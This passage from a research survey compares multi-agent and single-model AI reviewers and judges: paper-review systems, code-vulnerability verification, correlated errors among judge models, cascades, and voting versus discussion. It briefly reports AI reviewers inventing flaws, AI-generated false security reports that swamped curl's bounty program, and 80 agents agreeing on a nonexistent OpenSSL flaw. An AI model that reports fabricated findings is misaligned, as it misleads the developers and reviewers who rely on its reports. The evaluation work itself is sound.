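| GPT-5.5, one-sentence prompt | 60.5% | 63.9% |
| GPT-5.5, all the role instructions in one prompt | 61.3% | 81.1% |
| GPT-5.5, shorter version of those instructions | 68.9% | 76.1% |
| SKEPTHICAL | 70.6% | 76.7% |

SKEPTHICAL beat the long prompt by 9.3 points in astrophysics but trailed it by 4.4 points in machine learning, a gap that could be due to chance. Against the shorter prompt, its lead was under two points in both fields. SKEPTHICAL also used more calls than the single model and drew on models from three companies, so even its astrophysics lead may not be due to the roles.

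SKEPTHICAL's clearest advantage was in checking citations. It found 46.7% of the citation errors in astrophysics, and no other system found more than 26.7%. Its citation module has to read the cited papers. Claude Code, a general-purpose coding agent, had the same instructions and could have downloaded those papers, but never did. The separate role helped here by making sure the cited papers were read. SKEPTHICAL had no such lead in machine learning, perhaps because the models already knew that literature well enough to spot many of the errors.

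On copies without planted errors, only 2.8% of SKEPTHICAL's flags in astrophysics and 4.0% in machine learning were clearly false, so it didn't achieve this by flagging everything. *PRISM* (2026) found a similar combination in Reviewer2, another structured system. Reviewer2 identified 64% of critical flaws, compared with 31% for human reviewers, and invented about 3.6% of the flaws it reported. A different system in the same comparison invented 16.2% of the flaws it reported.

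Developers often justify roles with an ablation, which removes one part of a system and measures how much performance drops. Without its literature check, *FactReview* (2026) scored 14.6 points lower at finding known issues. *ScholarPeer* (2026) uses about 20 calls per review, and its reviews beat those of another AI reviewer 85% of the time. Without the agent that asks and answers questions about the paper, that rate fell to 59%. These results show that the missing work mattered, but not that it needed a separate reviewer, because an ablation removes the questions, the evidence and the computation along with the role.

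### Finding bugs and verifying them

False alarms are especially burdensome in code review because a developer may have to investigate each one. *Refute-or-Promote* (2026) describes how the software project curl ended its rewards for reporting security flaws after AI-generated submissions pushed the share of confirmed reports below 5%.

Adding reviewers can make this worse. *MultiVer* (2026) flags a program as vulnerable if any of its agents does. The full team caught 82.7% of vulnerable programs, up from 65.7% for the security agent alone. But it also flagged 85.0% of programs whose vulnerabilities developers had fixed. Its balanced accuracy was therefore about 49%, slightly worse than guessing.

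Averages can also make a team look better than its best member. In *Multi-Agent Code Verification via Information Theory* (2025), the average score rose from 32.8% with one agent to 72.4% with all four. But the single-agent average is low because three of the four agents are weak alone. The fourth, which checks correctness, scored 75.9% alone, so adding the other three brought no measurable improvement overall. The scores are all consistent with a test set of 29 programs, so the difference between 75.9% and 72.4% may be a single program.

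Anthropic's code-review tool tries to limit false alarms by verifying each finding before reporting it. *Refute-or-Promote* studies a similar process, in which reviewers must try to refute each suspected flaw. In one case, more than 80 agents, including some assigned to argue against the finding, unanimously agreed that the encryption software OpenSSL had a serious flaw. A single practical test showed that the flaw didn't exist. A verifier is most useful when it can get new evidence, such as by running the code, rather than just give another opinion on the same text.

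### The same number of calls

If three reviewers with different roles beat one reviewer, the improvement may come from having three attempts rather than from the different roles. *The More the Better?* (2026), which studies the review of financial material, therefore recommends comparing such a team with a single reviewer sampled three times. It also points out that a team can add only the detections that the single reviewer misses, while the number of false alarms it can add has no such limit. If one reviewer already catches 95% of the defects, the others can raise that by at most five percentage points. With the model Qwen3.5 27B, the team's balanced accuracy was no better than the single reviewer's, and it was worse without an instruction to decide only once.

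*At Equal Inference Cost, Multi-Agent Structure Does Not Beat a Single Frozen Agent* (2026) compared a team of agents in several roles with a single agent, holding the total number of calls fixed. On tasks that agents had to carry out, the two differed by 1.5 points, which could easily be chance. Even with two to three times as much computation, the team only matched the single agent. These were not judging tasks, so the result is only indirect evidence about reviewers.

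A better prompt can produce a similar gain for less money. Yang, He and colleagues (2026), in *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?*, tested code reviewers on bugs that people had confirmed. Prompts that encouraged the reviewer to explore the code improved detection by up to 5.8% and raised costs by 10%. Multi-agent set-ups improved detection by 4.7% but cost 5.55 times as much. The test counted only the bugs found, so it could not show whether either change also increased false alarms.

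Using a different model may help more than assigning a different role. Song compared pairs of reviews of material that Claude Opus 4.6 had written. Two reviews by Claude together found 42.7% of the planted errors, while one by Claude and one by GPT-5.4 found 56.7%. However, two reviews by GPT-5.4 found 52.4% on nearly the same material, which wasn't significantly less than the mixed pair found, so GPT-5.4 may just have been the better reviewer. The comparison again left out false alarms, and Song couldn't check the Claude reviews against their original outputs.

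### Panels that share their mistakes

Verga and colleagues made an influential case for mixed panels in 2024. According to the summary in *Office Comprehension Benchmark* (Shaik, Gomes and colleagues, 2026), they found that a diverse panel outperformed a single large judge and reduced bias. Shaik and colleagues also use a panel, in which models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic vote on each claim an answer should contain. Dropping any one of the three would leave between 78% and 89% of the panel's verdicts unchanged. Each judge therefore affects some verdicts, but this doesn't show that including it makes them more accurate.

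Repeated calls to the same model rarely give a panel differing verdicts. Mahmud sampled each of three models five times and took the majority verdict, which changed accuracy by between −1.3 and 0 points. All five verdicts were identical on 93–94% of the modules. Voting among three models from different companies did better, but only matched the best single model, at 97.4%.

Models from different companies also share many mistakes. Song cites a study of more than 350 models by Kim and colleagues (2025). On one set of tests, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time. Errors were more strongly correlated among larger and more accurate models, so improving every member of a panel may make the panel less diverse.

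Rao and Callison-Burch tested whether different kinds of judge make the same errors. They compared three language-model judges with Jev, a classifier that gives a probability for each permitted answer and writes no text. They took Jev's 12 most confident errors on each of seven sets of material, 84 in all, and checked the language models' verdicts on the same items. 96.0% of those verdicts matched Jev's wrong answer.

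Rao and Callison-Burch calculated that the figure would have been 50.3% if the errors had been independent. They based this on how often each judge gave the same wrong answer on other items with the same criterion and correct label. The 50.3% is high because it allows for habits such as marking everything low. The judges therefore made the same errors on these particular items more often than such habits would explain.

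Some of these errors may be debatable, since 62 of the 72 that came from sets with several human raters were on items where the raters disagreed. Still, replacing Jev with a second classifier gave a similar result, with 86.5% of verdicts repeating the second classifier's confident errors, compared with an expected 47.9%. When Rao and Callison-Burch combined the judges into a jury that took the median verdict, the jury was never significantly more accurate than its best judge.

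### Why a second judge may add little

A second judge can improve a result only where the first judge is wrong and the second is right, and it makes the result worse where the reverse is true. Suppose two judges are each right on 80 of 100 items, and the second judge's answers replace the first's 30 least certain verdicts. The first judge was right on 15 of those 30 items.

| | The judges err independently | The judges share most errors |
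|---|---|---|
| Right verdicts among the 70 the first judge keeps | 65 | 65 |
| Wrong verdicts that the second judge corrects | 12 of 15 | 2 of 15 |
| Right verdicts that the second judge leaves right | 12 of 15 | 14 of 15 |
| Right verdicts in total | 89 | 81 |

The second judge is equally accurate in both columns, yet the cascade gains nine points in one and only one point in the other.

Real cascades looked more like the second column. Those with Jev first and one of the cheaper language models as the fallback gained at most 2.7 points over the best single judge. That figure is optimistic because Rao and Callison-Burch chose the cut-off for passing verdicts to the fallback using the same answers on which they measured the gain. With more expensive fallbacks, no cascade beat the best single judge from either price range by more than 1.7 points.

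On the learners' essays, a second judge could make the marks much less accurate. The second classifier, Decider, was right on about 47% of the marks. Gemini was right on 9.4% of the marks that Decider got wrong and on 52.8% of those Decider got right. If Gemini had replaced 100 typical Decider marks, it would have corrected about five wrong marks and changed about 22 correct marks to wrong ones.

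A cascade also depends on the first judge being less confident when it is more likely to be wrong. With the medicines reply, a cheap judge that misses the interaction may pass the reply with complete confidence, and the stronger judge would then never receive it. Jev's confidence helped separate right marks from wrong ones on most of the material, but on the essays it did no better than chance.

The main benefit of a cascade is lower cost. When the language models judged one criterion at a time, a cascade that started with Jev could match the best model for less than half the cost on seven of the nine sets of material. For chemistry answers, it cost 6.6% as much. On the essays, it saved almost nothing, because nearly every mark had to go to the language model.

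### Voting or talking it over

Judges on a panel can also discuss the work before they decide. An early example was *ChatEval* (2023), by Chan and colleagues, in which models with different personas discussed answers. Unlike the advocates in a debate, these judges have no side to defend and may change their minds.

*Debate or Vote* (Choi, Zhu and Li, 2025) separated the effect of discussion from the effect of having several models. Five copies of a small model each answered questions alone. The researchers then either took a majority vote immediately or let the copies read one another's answers and revise their own before voting. Most of the seven tests used ordinary questions, but one was a judging task that required the models to match human preferences about chatbot replies.

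| Method | Qwen2.5-7B: all tests | Llama 3.1 8B: all tests | Qwen2.5-7B: judging task | Llama 3.1 8B: judging task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One model | 72.1% | 62.0% | 47.7% | 44.4% |
| Vote without discussion | 76.9% | 72.4% | 48.7% | 49.7% |
| Two rounds of discussion | 73.8% | 69.3% | 49.7% | 52.3% |
| Five rounds of discussion | 70.5% | 67.6% | 50.7% | 52.7% |

Voting scored higher than discussion on average, and longer discussions lowered the average scores. But much of Qwen's gap came from arithmetic, where voting scored 99% and two rounds of discussion scored 76%. Over the other six tests, the two methods were nearly level for Qwen (73.2% for voting and 73.4% for discussion), though voting still led by about 2.5 points for Llama. Discussion did slightly better on the judging task with both models, but all the scores on that task were close to the 50% expected from guessing, so they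 are weak evidence for either method.

Choi and colleagues also give a theoretical reason to expect little from discussion. Suppose each of five models has a 60% chance of choosing the right answer, and starts with three points of belief in that answer and two in the wrong one. On average, three of the five answers will be right and two wrong. A model that reads all five and adds a point for each ends with six to four, which is still 60%. Individual models may move in either direction, but discussion doesn't improve their beliefs on average. A majority vote before any discussion would be right about 68% of the time.

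This calculation assumes that models only count their peers' answers, but in a discussion judges can also give reasons. A lone judge that notices the bleeding risk would lose a majority vote, but in a discussion the others could read the objection, check it against the patient's question and change their verdicts. Choi and colleagues found that discussion improved when they gave correct answers more influence than wrong ones. In practice, that requires a way to recognise a correct answer, such as a source the judges can check.

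In a discussion, a confident majority can just as easily talk the one correct judge into a wrong answer. *Easier to Mislead Than to Correct* found that asking the judges to reason doesn't reliably prevent this.

A developer can reduce this risk by collecting blind verdicts first, then sharing the evidence behind a disagreement but not the vote count. The two judges that passed the medicines reply may then correct their verdicts after reading the warning in the ibuprofen leaflet. The judge that noticed the bleeding risk is less likely to drop the panel's only useful verdict, because it isn't told that it was outvoted.
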